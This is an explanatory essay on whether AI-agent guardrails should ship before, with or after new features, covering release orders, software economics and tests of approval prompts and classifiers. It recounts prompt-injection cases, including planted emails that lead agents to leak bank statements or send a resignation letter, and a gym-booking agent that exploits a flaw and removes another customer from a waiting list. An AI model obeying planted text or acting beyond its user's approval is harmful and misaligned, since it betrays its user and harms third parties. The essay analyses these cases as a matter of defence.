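# Whether safety guardrails for AI agents should ship with new features or after them

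## AI agents, guardrails and the four orders of release

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, that acts through tools such as a browser, a command shell or an email account, with limited step-by-step direction from a person. People use agents to write software, answer mail and buy things. A guardrail is any measure that prevents or limits harmful actions by an agent. Each time developers give an agent a new ability, they have to decide whether to release the guardrails for it before the ability, with it or after it. The same company often makes different choices for different products.

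### From answers to actions

The field has no standard definition of an agent, according to *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026), but the definitions in use all include a loop. A chatbot answers a question in one pass, while an agent works through a series of stages and then repeats them. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) lists eight stages: the agent takes in the request, retrieves information, reasons, plans, picks an action, carries it out, observes the result and reviews its own output. Simple agents skip some of these.

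Shahriar and colleagues also grade agents by authority, from level 0, which only recommends, to level 3, which plans and acts from end to end with little or no human involvement. The grade doesn't depend on the model's ability, so two agents built on the same model can be at levels 1 and 3, depending only on whether a person must approve actions in advance.

A chatbot that makes something up gives the user a wrong answer, but an agent that does so may carry out a wrong action, as Osmani writes in *Lesson 10* of a course on building agents. The user can check a wrong answer and discard it, but can't take back an email the agent has already sent.

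Suppose an agent can read its user's inbox and calendar and pay with the user's card, and the user asks it to go through last night's email and book their trip to the Lisbon conference. The agent opens the messages, finds the invitation with the dates, compares flights and hotels, pays, and writes to the organisers to confirm. Much of what it reads during this task comes from people the user has never met.

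Prompt injection exploits this by hiding instructions in content the agent reads, to turn it against its user. The inbox is an obvious place to hide them, since anyone who knows the address can send text there. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) gives almost this example: a user asks an agent to answer the overnight email, one message contains planted text, and the agent finds the user's bank statements and sends them to the attacker. Instructions planted in a guest review on a hotel listing can similarly steer the agent to the wrong hotel or to the user's card details.

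OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a stranger version, which the company found in its own testing. A planted email told the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. Later, the user asked for an out-of-office reply. While working on it, the agent came across the email, treated the text as an order, and resigned on the user's behalf.

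Willison (2026), a programmer who follows these attacks closely, calls the combination that makes data theft possible the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. The travel agent has all three because its job requires them.

An agent can also cause harm without an attacker. It might see that the conference overlaps with a family holiday and cancel the holiday flights to clear the calendar. Hong and colleagues cite a test in which an airline's agent can wrongly cancel a flight the passenger has already flown. In August 2026, the Australian press reported a real case in which a man had asked OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, to book him a gym class. *AI agent hacks gym booking system* (Sharma, 2026) reports that the agent, running on the Claude model, found a flaw in the booking software and reserved classes months earlier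 than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the government's cyber security agency, pointed out that the user had not explicitly approved the removal and that the agent could not reverse it.

Hong and colleagues separate security, which concerns adversaries, from safety, which concerns accidents. This distinction may not affect the choice of guardrail, since a rule that refunds above $50 need approval (their example) stops both theft and mistakes.

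### Kinds of guardrail, and which of them hold

*How we contain Claude across products*, by engineers at Anthropic, divides the risk of an agent into how likely a failure is and how much damage one failure could do. Some guardrails reduce the likelihood, and others cap the damage.

Environment limits do the latter by restricting what the agent can reach. Examples include a sandbox (a closed-off area in which programs run), a virtual machine (a simulated computer inside the real one) and a block on network traffic. The travel agent could run on a virtual machine that connects only to the mail server, two airlines and a hotel site. Anthropic's engineers reason that if the user's bank password never enters that machine, no careless user, erring model or attacker can leak it from there.

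Restricted permissions limit what the agent may do with the things it can reach. For example, it can read mail but not delete it, or pay with a card capped at €800. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six agencies from five countries wrote together, treats this principle of least privilege as critical. Its example of neglecting the principle is a calendar bot that has access to everyone's meetings instead of only those of the person asking.

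How reliably a permission limits an agent depends on where the rule is enforced. In the airline test, the rule against cancelling a flown flight is in the model's instructions, so the model can get it wrong. The airline could instead have its booking software check the flight's status and refuse the cancellation. Hong and colleagues call such checks symbolic guardrails, while neural guardrails use another model to judge what the agent is doing. Only symbolic guardrails can guarantee that an action will not happen. By Hong and colleagues' count, they could enforce 74% of the requirements in three sets of agent tests, mostly through simple checks. The other 26% still depend on the judgement of a model or a person.

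Model-layer guardrails make harmful actions less likely but not impossible. They include training a model to ignore planted instructions, written rules in its prompt, and classifiers, which are separate models that review each action before it runs. They can be very effective. Anthropic puts the success rate of injection attacks on one of its models at roughly 0.1% for a single attempt, but attackers can keep trying, and the rate rises to 5–6% after a hundred attempts by an attacker who adapts.

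An approval prompt asks the user to allow or refuse one action before the agent takes it. OpenAI's agents pause like this before completing a purchase or sending an email. The pause can be reliable if ordinary code imposes it and the model cannot skip it. The six agencies insist that designers or operators, not the agent, determine when approval is necessary. But the user's decision depends on attention, which declines as prompts accumulate, a problem known as approval fatigue.

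Monitoring with rollback happens last. The operator logs what the agent does, looks for departures from its usual behaviour, and undoes the damage or returns the system to an earlier state. Rollback can restore a deleted calendar entry, but it can't undo sending a letter of resignation. Detection can also fail. Anthropic's engineers warn that once planted text has steered an agent into sending data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised request.

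Environment limits and code-enforced permissions set a firm bound on what an agent can do, while classifiers, training, human approval and monitoring make harm less likely. A firm bound can still leave a gap. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, had a network block that allowed traffic to Anthropic's own servers because the product cannot run without them. An outside party showed that a planted file could contain both instructions and an attacker's access key. Claude then uploaded the user's documents to the attacker's Anthropic account, even though the block worked as specified. Anthropic has since closed that route, but every address on a list of permitted sites raises the same question of what someone can do there.

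### Four orders of release

With guardrails of such different kinds, a developer can put a feature and its protection into users' hands in four orders.

| Order | Who has the feature | State of its guardrails at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Gated release | No users yet | Release waits until they pass a stated test |
| Joint release | All users | They arrive with the feature and are on by default |
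| Limited preview | A small or restricted group | Still under construction |
| Release first | All users | The main ones do not exist yet, or are off |

For the travel agent, a gated release would withhold booking until, say, fewer than one in a thousand planted emails got through in a fixed set of trials. Joint release would introduce booking, the spending cap and the network block for everyone on the same day. A limited preview would give booking to a few hundred volunteers while engineers were still tuning the classifier. Under release first, everyone could book immediately, and the cap would follow in an update.

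Real launches don't always fit one of the four orders exactly. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it judged the potential damage too great. It said it expected broader release of models with similar abilities as safeguards mature and defenders harden critical systems. This is close to a gated release, although "mature" is not yet defined as a pass-or-fail test. Cowork is a clearer example of joint release because its first version already ran inside a virtual machine. Anthropic's auto mode, in which a classifier replaces most approval prompts in the coding agent Claude Code, began as a limited research preview on the Team plan (*Auto mode for Claude Code*).

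Claude Code shows that an order of release only makes sense for a specific guardrail. At launch, the agent could read files freely but had to ask before it wrote a file, ran a command or used the network, so for approval prompts this was joint release. The sandbox came later, after approval fatigue had set in, so for the sandbox the same launch was release first. Anyone who calls such a launch responsible or reckless has to say which of the two guardrails was supposed to make it safe.

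The six agencies recommend secure defaults and phased deployment, which amounts to a limited preview followed by joint release. Osmani opposes adding safety at the end and is also nearest to joint release. OpenAI favours launching with guardrails in place and strengthening them afterwards, while Anthropic has used each order in the table for at least one product. OpenClaw's default settings put it closest to release first.

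### Present, on by default, effective

A developer who writes that safeguards "shipped with" a feature may mean that they were present somewhere in the product, that they were on by default, or that they stopped the harm. Products often meet one of these standards but not the next.

OpenClaw has a fairly strict sandbox. In its standard form, programs inside it have no network access. But according to OpenClaw's documentation, the sandbox is off by default, so the agent's commands run directly on the owner's machine until the owner changes a setting. One of the two settings that turn the sandbox on still leaves the agent's main session outside it. Because a typical new user gets no protection from the sandbox, this is release first by the definitions above, no matter how early the code was written.

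In May 2026, according to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, Claude Code users similarly had to turn on the sandbox with a command, and if it could not start, for instance because a component was missing, the agent showed a warning and ran commands without it. The six agencies instead ask for systems that stop and call a person when something is uncertain. Claude Code users without the sandbox still had approval prompts, however, so the gap was smaller than OpenClaw's.

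There are decent reasons to leave a guardrail off by default. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* describes a setting that disables features an attacker could use to extract data and limits browsing to stored copies of web pages. OpenAI calls it "not necessary for most users", and an AI travel agent that saw only stored pages could hardly book a flight at today's fare. Willison likes the design but infers from it that ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect against a determined data thief. OpenAI and Willison can both be right. An optional guardrail protects the people who know they need it, and companies should not count it as protection for everyone else when they announce a launch.

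Approval prompts in Claude Code are a harder case, because they were on from the first day. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of them. That figure proves little by itself, since most of the commands were probably harmless. To test the prompts, the company paid 1,053 people to do coding work and had one prompt in each session replaced with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 of them refused it. The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than real users, and Anthropic published the result to justify replacing the prompts with auto mode. Even with a generous allowance for both limitations, a guardrail that about six in seven people click through does not give the protection its presence suggests.

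It was still a joint release, because that definition covers only timing and defaults, not whether the guardrail works. Of the four orders, only gated release requires the guardrail to be effective, and how much that requirement means depends on the stated test. At launch, Claude Code would have passed a test of whether a prompt appears before every risky command, but it would probably have failed a test of whether bored users catch planted commands.

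The remaining guardrails are those that developers cannot finish without data from use. The six agencies recommend alerts that fire when an agent departs from its behavioural baseline, but an agent that nobody has used has no baseline, so a monitor switched on at launch would have nothing to compare against. Strict gating is also impossible here, unless testers can stand in for users. That leaves a limited preview or release first, which differ in how many people are exposed to the risk while the data comes in. A preview can also use guardrails that need no such data. The travel agent's volunteers could have a low spending cap and an agent that drafts emails without sending them, and the developer could loosen both limits as the monitor improves. The agencies similarly recommend increasing an agent's independence in steps.

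Developers can overstate how much they need real users, though. When OpenAI launched Atlas, its browser with a built-in agent, the guardrails were on, but nobody could say how effective they were. In a statement that Willison quoted, OpenAI's security chief listed these overlapping guardrails and conceded that prompt injection remained unsolved. OpenAI then trained a model to attack the agent, letting it try each planted message in a simulator, study how the agent responded and revise the attack. The model found strategies that neither human testers nor outside reports had turned up, and in December 2025 OpenAI sent all Atlas users a version of the agent trained to resist them. OpenAI also feeds in techniques it sees real attackers use, so public use does help. But the resignation letter attack came from the simulator, which can run without a public launch.

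## Arguments and economic models for each order

The case for putting guardrails first is decades older than AI agents. It has several premises, and one can be false even if the others are true. They also do not all support the same order of release.

### The case for guardrails first

The oldest premise is about how people notice mistakes. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out eight principles of secure design, including fail-safe defaults. The lecture slides *Design Principles for Security-conscious Systems* summarize this principle as "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion". A system that follows it refuses every action that nobody has specifically allowed.

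Guardrails that are too strict lead users to complain, but guardrails that are too loose can go unnoticed until harm occurs. Suppose the AI travel agent may visit only the sites on a list, and an engineer forgets to include a hotel chain. Bookings fail, users complain, and the engineer adds the chain within hours. If the agent may instead visit any site except those on a list, and the engineer forgets a dangerous one, everything seems to work until someone exploits the gap.

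This is a good argument for joint release, but it doesn't show that a developer should hold back the whole product until the guardrails pass a test.

The principle also assumes that refusing is safe. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* illustrates the principle with a shop's emergency exit, which keeps outsiders out but lets people inside leave. A door that stayed locked to everyone would be deadly in a fire. Massacci argues in *Is 'deny access' a valid 'fail-safe default' principle for building security* that denying access may no longer be enough as a safe default now that computers control cars and planes. Agents have a milder version of this problem. If a block stops the travel agent after it cancels the old flight but before it buys the new one, the traveller has no flight. Refusing at the start of a task is nearly always harmless, but for half-finished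 tasks a developer has to work out which state is safe.

Another argument is about who pays for protection. *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk* (2023), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and nine partner agencies, criticizes software makers for relying on patches that customers have to apply at their own expense after installing the product. CISA wants products to be secure by design, with the customer's security set as a business goal before development starts. It also wants them to be secure by default, so that they resist common attacks out of the box at no extra charge, just as new cars come with seat belts. Customers who turn a protection off should be told that they are taking a risk. OpenClaw gets this backwards, because its users have to turn the sandbox on.

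CISA would make security "a critical prerequisite to features and speed to market" and allow only products that meet both standards to ship. This is close to gated release, although CISA sets no pass mark. The agency admits that development may cost more and that such products will still have vulnerabilities. It expects makers to recover some of this through lower maintenance and patching costs. The law firm ZwillGen (2023) reports that a second version, released in October 2023 after a listening tour, put more weight on makers' responsibility for security.

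CISA also says that the necessary investment cannot be "bolted on" later, which is true of only some guardrails. One of its examples is choosing a programming language that rules out a large class of memory errors. A company that later switches languages has to rewrite the program. Keeping a user's passwords off the machine where an agent runs is a similar decision, because other parts of the product come to depend on it. A classifier is much easier to add afterwards, as Anthropic did with auto mode. "Guardrails first" is therefore most convincing for decisions about architecture.

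The most general premise comes from David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), he described what people now call the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can change it cheaply but do not know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, so many people and businesses depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. In one of his examples, a British royal commission in the early days of the motor car considered dust from untarred roads the most serious problem with cars.

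An agent could follow the same course within months. If a million people have set up routines in which the agent sends email without asking, a new approval step will break those routines, and many users will turn the step off or complain until the developer does. Including the step at launch would have avoided this, because users would not yet have had routines to break.

Collingridge's dilemma includes an argument against early control, although people usually cite it in support. A developer who builds guardrails before anyone has used the feature may well be guarding against risks that turn out not to matter. Collingridge's own answer was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, so that a mistake discovered late does little damage. The six agencies' guidance on agents similarly ranks "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains", as quoted in the TinyFish newsletter.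 A limited preview fits this advice better than either strict gating or an open launch, because a developer can quickly change the rules for a few hundred volunteers.

### Do late fixes cost more?

Software engineers have long estimated how much more it costs to fix mistakes late. The best-known estimates come from Barry Boehm's *Software Engineering Economics* (1981), which shows the cost of fixing a mistake in a large project rising about a hundredfold before the code is delivered. If anything similar held for guardrails, a delay of a few weeks at the start would nearly always be worth it.

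Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are delayed issues harder to resolve?*, traced the evidence and found that nearly every citation led back to Boehm's book or to related work. The book's data came from large 1970s systems at four companies, which never published the individual data points. Menzies and colleagues also checked a 2004 paper on NASA projects that listed nine studies in support of the effect. Only one was based on real project data, and several were fictitious examples.

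The belief still persists. A blog review of the study, It Will Never Work in Theory's *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (2021), reports that all four undergraduate textbooks on the reviewer's shelf taught the exponential rise. The original claim was that early mistakes cost more to fix the later they are detected, but some people have reversed it when repeating it. *Diseased disciplines*, a forum post, describes a chart that shows fixes in the field costing more the earlier the mistake was made.

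To test it, Menzies and colleagues used records from 171 software projects that ran between 2006 and 2014, mostly in the United States and Mexico. Developers logged their work by the minute and noted the phases in which each defect arose and was removed. The researchers divided the time a team spent on a review or test by the number of defects the team removed during it, so the time per fix includes finding the problem and checking the repair.

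The hundredfold rise did not appear in the data. Mistakes from before development began took a median of 10 minutes to fix at design inspection and 11 minutes in system testing. Mistakes in the requirements took 13 minutes at the first review and 24 in system testing, but the times varied so much that this difference was not statistically significant. The only comparison that passed the researchers' tests was for mistakes made in planning, which took 8 minutes to fix if the team caught them at once and 24 if it caught them in unit testing, when developers try out individual pieces of code. Even among the slowest tenth of fixes, the largest increase was threefold.

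The Shape of Code's *increase in defect fixing costs with distance from original mistake* (2021) fits a curve to 7,000 defects from one project. In that fit, the time to fix a defect grows roughly with the square root of the number of phases between the mistake and its repair, so quadrupling the number of phases only about doubles the time.

For anyone deciding when to release an agent, the main weakness of the 2016 study is that its data stop before delivery. Menzies and colleagues answer that the older studies reported steep rises before delivery too, so the effect should have been visible. That is a fair reply to Boehm's curve, but the study still has no data on the cost of repairing a product that people are using. The projects were also small, with a median team of six people and a median length of two months, and all followed a disciplined method developed by the employer of two of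 the authors. The study did not record how severe the defects were, and the authors accept that early mistakes in architecture may still be very expensive to reverse.

So the evidence does not support a general rule that late fixes cost many times more, and the case for early guardrails should not rely on one. It doesn't need to, because the engineer's time is rarely the main problem with a late guardrail. If the travel agent has already sent a stranger the user's bank statements, it hardly matters whether the repair takes 13 minutes or 24. The more important problems are the harm done before the repair and the habits that have formed around the unguarded version, and the data measure neither.

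### Learning from use

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* makes the best-known argument on the other side. OpenAI says it used to expect advanced AI to arrive in one sudden jump. To practice for that, it treated existing systems with more caution than they seemed to need, which is why it at first withheld GPT-2, an early language model, in 2019. It now expects a series of systems, each somewhat more useful than the last. If that is right, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

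OpenAI calls this approach iterative deployment and gives three reasons for it. Real use reveals threats and kinds of misuse that theory and laboratory tests miss, society gets time to adapt while the systems are still fairly weak, and people get the benefits sooner. For example, if an agent would save each user an hour of form-filling a week, users lose that hour every week it stays in testing.

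The argument depends on lessons carrying over from one system to the next. OpenAI itself writes that insights from earlier models are useful but not definitive for later ones. The argument also depends on mistakes with the current system being survivable, which is plausible for an agent that books hotels but less so for one that administers a hospital's network.

Even if both conditions hold, the argument favours releasing in small steps, each of which can have its guardrails on, rather than releasing features before their guardrails. OpenAI writes in the same document that the best time to act is before risks fully materialise. Where a risk looks unacceptable, it may test in controlled settings, confine the system to a restricted environment or admit only trusted users. Admitting only trusted users is a limited preview.

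A preview can supply nearly all of the learning about common problems. A statistical rule of thumb is that if a problem occurs once in every *n* user-weeks (one user-week is one person using the product for one week), about 3*n* user-weeks of use give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A preview with 1,000 users that lasts eight weeks provides 8,000 user-weeks, so it will probably reveal any problem that occurs more often than once in about 2,700 user-weeks. That includes most of the problems that make an agent annoying and many of those that make it harmful. A launch to a million users would provide the same amount of use in under an hour and a half, but few companies could review the reports that quickly.

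A preview reveals little about rare problems or about attackers, who have little reason to study a product with 1,000 users. Volunteers may also be more careful than the public, and a preview does nothing to help society adapt. A wide launch has real advantages in these respects, but the developer learns about rare disasters only after they have harmed people.

Testing can also continue after a wide launch. *Postrelease Testing and Software Release Policy for Enterprise-Level Systems* models custom-built business software and compares ending testing on release day with continuing it for a time afterward. With continued testing, the best release date is earlier and the product launches with more undetected bugs. Users still meet fewer failures and the total expected cost falls, because testers keep finding bugs before users run into them. A developer who releases first can cite this result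 only if its testers keep testing after launch.

### Sell first, fix later

Unlike these arguments, economic models try to explain what companies will do if left to themselves. In *Sell First, Fix Later* (2006), Arora, Caulkins and Telang model a software firm that chooses when to release a product and how much to invest in fixing it afterwards. A later release has fewer bugs, but the firm gives up sales in the meantime. The other important variable is the size of the market.

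The central observation is that a patch, like software itself, costs almost nothing to copy. The firm pays to write it once, however many customers receive it. A stripped-down version of the trade-off, much simpler than the published model, shows why this matters. Let *N* be the number of customers, *g* the extra profit per customer from releasing early, *d* the amount per customer that the firm loses because buyers dislike bugs, and *F* the one-off cost of the patch. Releasing early pays if

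*N*(*g* − *d*) > *F*.

Suppose early release gains a firm *g* = $3 per customer, bugs reduce that gain by *d* = $2, and a patch costs *F* = $500,000. With 100,000 customers, releasing early nets $100,000, which doesn't cover the patch, so the firm waits and tests. With a million customers, it nets $1 million, so the firm releases early and repairs later. The loss from bugs per customer is the same in both cases, but the fixed cost of the patch is spread over more customers in the second.

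A carmaker that sells a faulty brake has to pay a mechanic to fix every car. If each repair costs *r*, the condition becomes *N*(*g* − *d* − *r*) > 0, and *N* no longer affects whether it holds. In the published model, too, market size does not affect the quality of physical goods. At comparable costs, a software monopolist in that model releases a buggier product than a maker of physical goods but invests more in fixing it.

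*Sell First, Fix Later*, the working-paper version by Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2003), adds that patching and early entry reinforce each other, because a firm that invests more in its ability to patch can enter the market sooner. When two firms compete, the one whose product offers customers more value always enters earlier than a monopolist would. Its product has more bugs at first, but it makes up for this with an earlier start and better patching, so a poor first version doesn't prove that a company is careless.

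Surprisingly, a monopolist in the model releases software later and with fewer bugs than is socially optimal. The likely reason is again market size. A monopolist keeps its price high and sells to fewer people than could benefit, so it gains less from releasing early. Someone choosing on behalf of society would want the product to reach everyone who values it above the near-zero cost of a copy, and that larger market favours an earlier and buggier release.

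The result is a reason not to assume that later is always better, but it applies to some agent guardrails more than others. A corrected permission rule costs nothing to copy. A classifier that reviews every action uses computing power each time it runs, so it is a little more like the brake repair. A developer that hosts an agent on its own servers can update everyone at once, while software on users' own machines is protected only if the users install the patch. Microsoft fixed the flaw behind the WannaCry attack in March 2017, but the attack still hit more than 200,000 computers two months later.

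If buyers know about bugs and suffer from them, a buggy product sells for less, which gives the seller a reason to care. Agents can weaken this incentive because much of the harm they do may fall on someone other than the buyer. For example, the customer whom the gym-booking agent removed from a waiting list had not bought the agent.

### Who bears the harm

Anderson, in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), argues that bad incentives cause insecurity at least as much as bad technology does. His first example is fraud at cash machines. In the United States, a bank that disputed a customer's complaint had to prove the customer wrong, but in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks there became careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks spent less on security but had much less fraud, because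 they spent the money more effectively.

Sometimes the victim has no part in the transaction. For example, attackers can take over thousands of home computers and use them to flood a website with traffic. Anderson reports the economist Hal Varian's observation that people might pay $100 for software to protect their own computer but would hardly pay $1 to stop it being used against Amazon. The owner of an agent faces the same choice if the agent responds to a planted email by forwarding it to everyone in the owner's address book.

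Anderson also explains why sellers hurry. In many software markets, a product becomes more valuable as more people use it, the first copy is expensive while further copies are nearly free, and customers find it costly to switch. These features tend to leave one dominant firm, so getting in early is very valuable. He calls the attitude "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" perfectly rational in such markets. A platform also has to attract other developers, and strict security makes their work harder. In Windows NT, he writes, most applications ran with administrator privileges or needed dangerously powerful services, which often made its access controls irrelevant. This is better evidence for Collingridge than Boehm's curve is, because the controls existed but the software people had built around them depended on bypassing them.

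Agents are less clearly this kind of market. A traveller gains little from other people using the same booking agent, and could try a rival's next month. But an agent would be harder to leave if it had learned the user's habits, or if thousands of businesses had connected their services to it.

Buyers could still reward careful sellers if they could recognise them. Anderson uses the economist George Akerlof's used-car market to show what happens when they can't. Of 200 cars, half are good and worth $3,000 each, and half are bad and worth $1,000 each. Only the sellers know which is which. Buyers start by offering the average, $2,000, but owners of good cars won't sell at that price. Once buyers notice that only bad cars are on offer, the price falls to $1,000. Guardrails are similar, because a customer can see whether an agent has an approval prompt but can't easily tell whether it stops anything.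 A company that spends eight weeks making its guardrail work may not be able to charge more than one that didn't.

Anderson found that whether independent testing solves this problem depends on who pays the tester. Governments had reason to be strict when they evaluated products they relied on themselves. Under later schemes, vendors paid for the evaluation and could shop around for the most lenient evaluator. A gated release has the same flaw if the developer chooses both the test and the tester.

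### A worked example

Suppose a developer has finished an agent that a million people want to use. It is worth $2 a week to each of them, before subtracting what they pay for it. Without its main guardrail, the agent causes ordinary harm, such as wrong bookings and wasted money, averaging $1.50 per user per week. The guardrail will take eight more weeks to finish.

If the developer releases now, society gains 50 cents per user-week compared with waiting, or $4 million over eight weeks with a million users. Anyone who argues for waiting has to explain why users should forgo that gain.

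If there is also rare, severe harm that averages $1 per user-week, such as a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing $100,000, each user-week costs society a net 50 cents, and releasing first loses $4 million.

The seller's calculation is different. Suppose it earns $1 of the $2 as its fee and bears a fifth of the $2.50 in harm, or 50 cents, through refunds, lawsuits and lost reputation. It then makes 50 cents per user-week, so it releases the feature.

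| Choice for the eight weeks | Net value per user-week | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the guardrail | none | $0 |
| Release to all, ordinary harm only | +$0.50 | +$4 million |
| Release to all, severe harm included | −$0.50 | −$4 million |
| The same release, to the seller alone | +$0.50 | +$4 million |
| Preview for 1,000 users, severe harm included | −$0.50 | −$4,000 |

The seller would have to bear more than 40% of the harm before waiting became more profitable. A court or legislature could raise the seller's share, but *A Comparative Analysis of Software Liability Policies*, a modelling study, finds that making vendors pay for customers' losses is often inefficient. Vendors tend to respond by raising prices to restrict use. The study favours security standards where attackers rarely strike before a patch exists, and sharing patching costs where they often do.

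The preview costs so little that it pays off even if the developer learns very little from it. If the finished guardrail removes $2 of the $2.50 in harm, each week of full, guarded use is worth $1.5 million. A preview that shortens the work by one week would then return 375 times its $4,000 cost.

The same numbers can be used to test the argument from learning. If releasing to everyone cuts the remaining work from eight weeks to six, society loses $3 million during those six weeks and gains $3 million in the next two, when the guardrail is in place, so the net result is the same as waiting. To beat a preview, a full release has to finish the guardrail in less than three-quarters of the time the preview would take. That could happen if the missing data concern rare events, but it seems unlikely if the engineers already have more bug reports than they can handle.

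The developer can also add protection in parts instead of waiting until week eight for all of it. If the severe harm consists of fraudulent payments, a $1,000 spending cap reduces it from $1 to one cent per user-week, and engineers could probably add the cap in a day. As long as the cap doesn't interfere with ordinary bookings, releasing with it gains $3.9 million over the eight weeks before the classifier is finished. The cap wouldn't protect against stolen documents, which would need a separate limit.

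The example leaves out how harm is distributed and whether it can be reversed, both of which would change the answer. It adds up all harm as money, so 80 people who each lose $100,000 count the same as eight million people who each lose a dollar, even though some of the 80 might never recover. Irreversible harm also makes waiting more valuable than the table shows, because a developer who waits can still release next month but can't take back a medical record once it leaks.

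The calculation also assumes that the developer knows how likely the severe harm is. If the true chance is one in 200,000 instead of one in 100,000, releasing first breaks even. A preview can't show which rate is right, because its 8,000 user-weeks would most likely include no severe case at either one. The probability of that is 92% at the higher rate and 96% at the lower. The developer has to estimate the rate by other means, such as simulated attacks, or use limits that make the estimate matter less.

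The harm would not stay constant for eight weeks either, because attackers learn which planted messages work, and a million users are a better target than a thousand. Harm per user therefore probably rises with both time and popularity. Anderson gives a reason to expect attackers to stay ahead of defenders. He imagines a program with a million bugs, each of which turns up once in a billion hours of testing. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds about one. A defender who tests for 10 million hours a year finds thousands, but has only about a 1% chance of having found the attacker's bug. (Anderson puts it at 10%, which would take ten times as many hours.) One solution he considers is to make the security-critical part of the system small enough that testers can find all its bugs. He doubted that platform companies would do this, because it would make work harder for the developers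 they want to attract. For agents, his argument favours a small, strict sandbox over a classifier that has to recognise every possible attack.

The calculation also leaves out rivals. If another company launches an unguarded agent in the first week, some of the million people will use that one, and waiting no longer prevents the whole $4 million loss. This is one reason companies weaken their safety commitments. Each company can reason that its own restraint would achieve little because the others will launch anyway. If they all launch, the million people get unguarded agents and the full loss occurs, which no single company could have prevented. Competition can also affect repairs. *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2010) studied flaws that several vendors shared and found that the time a vendor took to patch depended partly on its competitors.

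## Controlled tests of what guardrails prevent and cost

The risk of delaying a guardrail depends on how much harm it prevents and how much useful work it blocks. If it prevents most harm and barely slows the agent down, there is little reason to release the feature without it. If it still allows a lot of harm, releasing it with the feature doesn't make the feature safe, and the developer may do better with a small preview or a hard limit on what the agent can access.

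In the worked example, the unguarded agent provided $2 of value per user-week and caused $2.50 of harm. A guardrail that prevented a third of the harm would turn that 50-cent loss into a 33-cent gain. If it also stopped the agent from finishing one task in ten, the gain would fall by 20 cents. Researchers have measured reductions in harm and in completed tasks of about these sizes, but not for the same guardrail.

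### People against a classifier

In the August 2026 study, 1,053 paid testers each faced one dangerous command, and only 143 (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic also tested auto mode on the same commands, and it blocked 937 (89%). The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. The study changed only the text of the prompt, so nothing dangerous ran.

Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and testers blocked 6 that auto mode allowed. That leaves 137 that both blocked and 110 that neither blocked. Using both would have stopped 943 commands, 6 more than auto mode alone, so prompts this frequent would add almost nothing to auto mode.

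The testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Users might therefore answer more carefully if a classifier passed them only a few doubtful commands, although even early on the testers approved about five in six dangerous ones. If a developer relied on approval prompts to pass a gated release, a short test with fresh testers would overstate how well the prompts work after a long day's work.

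The setting was artificial and Anthropic was testing its own product, though the testers may have been more careful than usual because they knew about the evaluation. The results also don't include a false alarm rate. A classifier that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053 commands, so readers need the share of harmless commands blocked, alongside the 89%, to judge how much the guardrail disrupts ordinary work. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts but points out that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands.

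### Harder cases

Those commands were an easy case because they were clearly dangerous. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test of an early version of auto mode on 128 scenarios where it was unclear what the agent was allowed to do. Auto mode missed 81% of the unsafe actions, partly because many of them were file edits that never reached the classifier. Anthropic has strengthened auto mode since then, so the figure may not describe the current version, but the result suggests the 89% depends heavily on which commands were tested.

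Some of that strengthening came from an outside test. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes a pilot in which the company, a British AI safety start-up, inserted failures and attacks into records of real coding sessions. The pilot took two weeks, according to Anthropic. Apollo shared the successful attacks and its recommendations with Anthropic, which gave the classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo then retested the classifier on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. It now caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across the shared and unseen attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo had designed the attacks to find weaknesses, so the miss rate in ordinary use could be quite different.

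A gain of this size in a few weeks makes a short delay before launch look more worthwhile. The pilot relied on real sessions, but a developer could record those among its own staff. Apollo Research expects to run such tests on a separate schedule from model releases, repeating them when a new version of the guardrail ships or when models become riskier. A developer that gates a release on a single guardrail test at launch would miss both kinds of change.

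Apollo also found a design problem that more testing may not solve. A guardrail can intervene when the agent makes a risky change or wait until the agent runs or publishes it. Intervening early blocks work that might have turned out harmless, while waiting leaves only a few chances to prevent the harm.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes harm that a classifier can't detect from the command alone. Programmers use the command "make clean" to delete temporary files, but a file in the project determines what it deletes, which can include the entire source code. The researchers built a system called Caper that first runs each command in a sandbox and has a separate model review the changes. If that model rejects the changes, Caper undoes them and gives the agent the reason.

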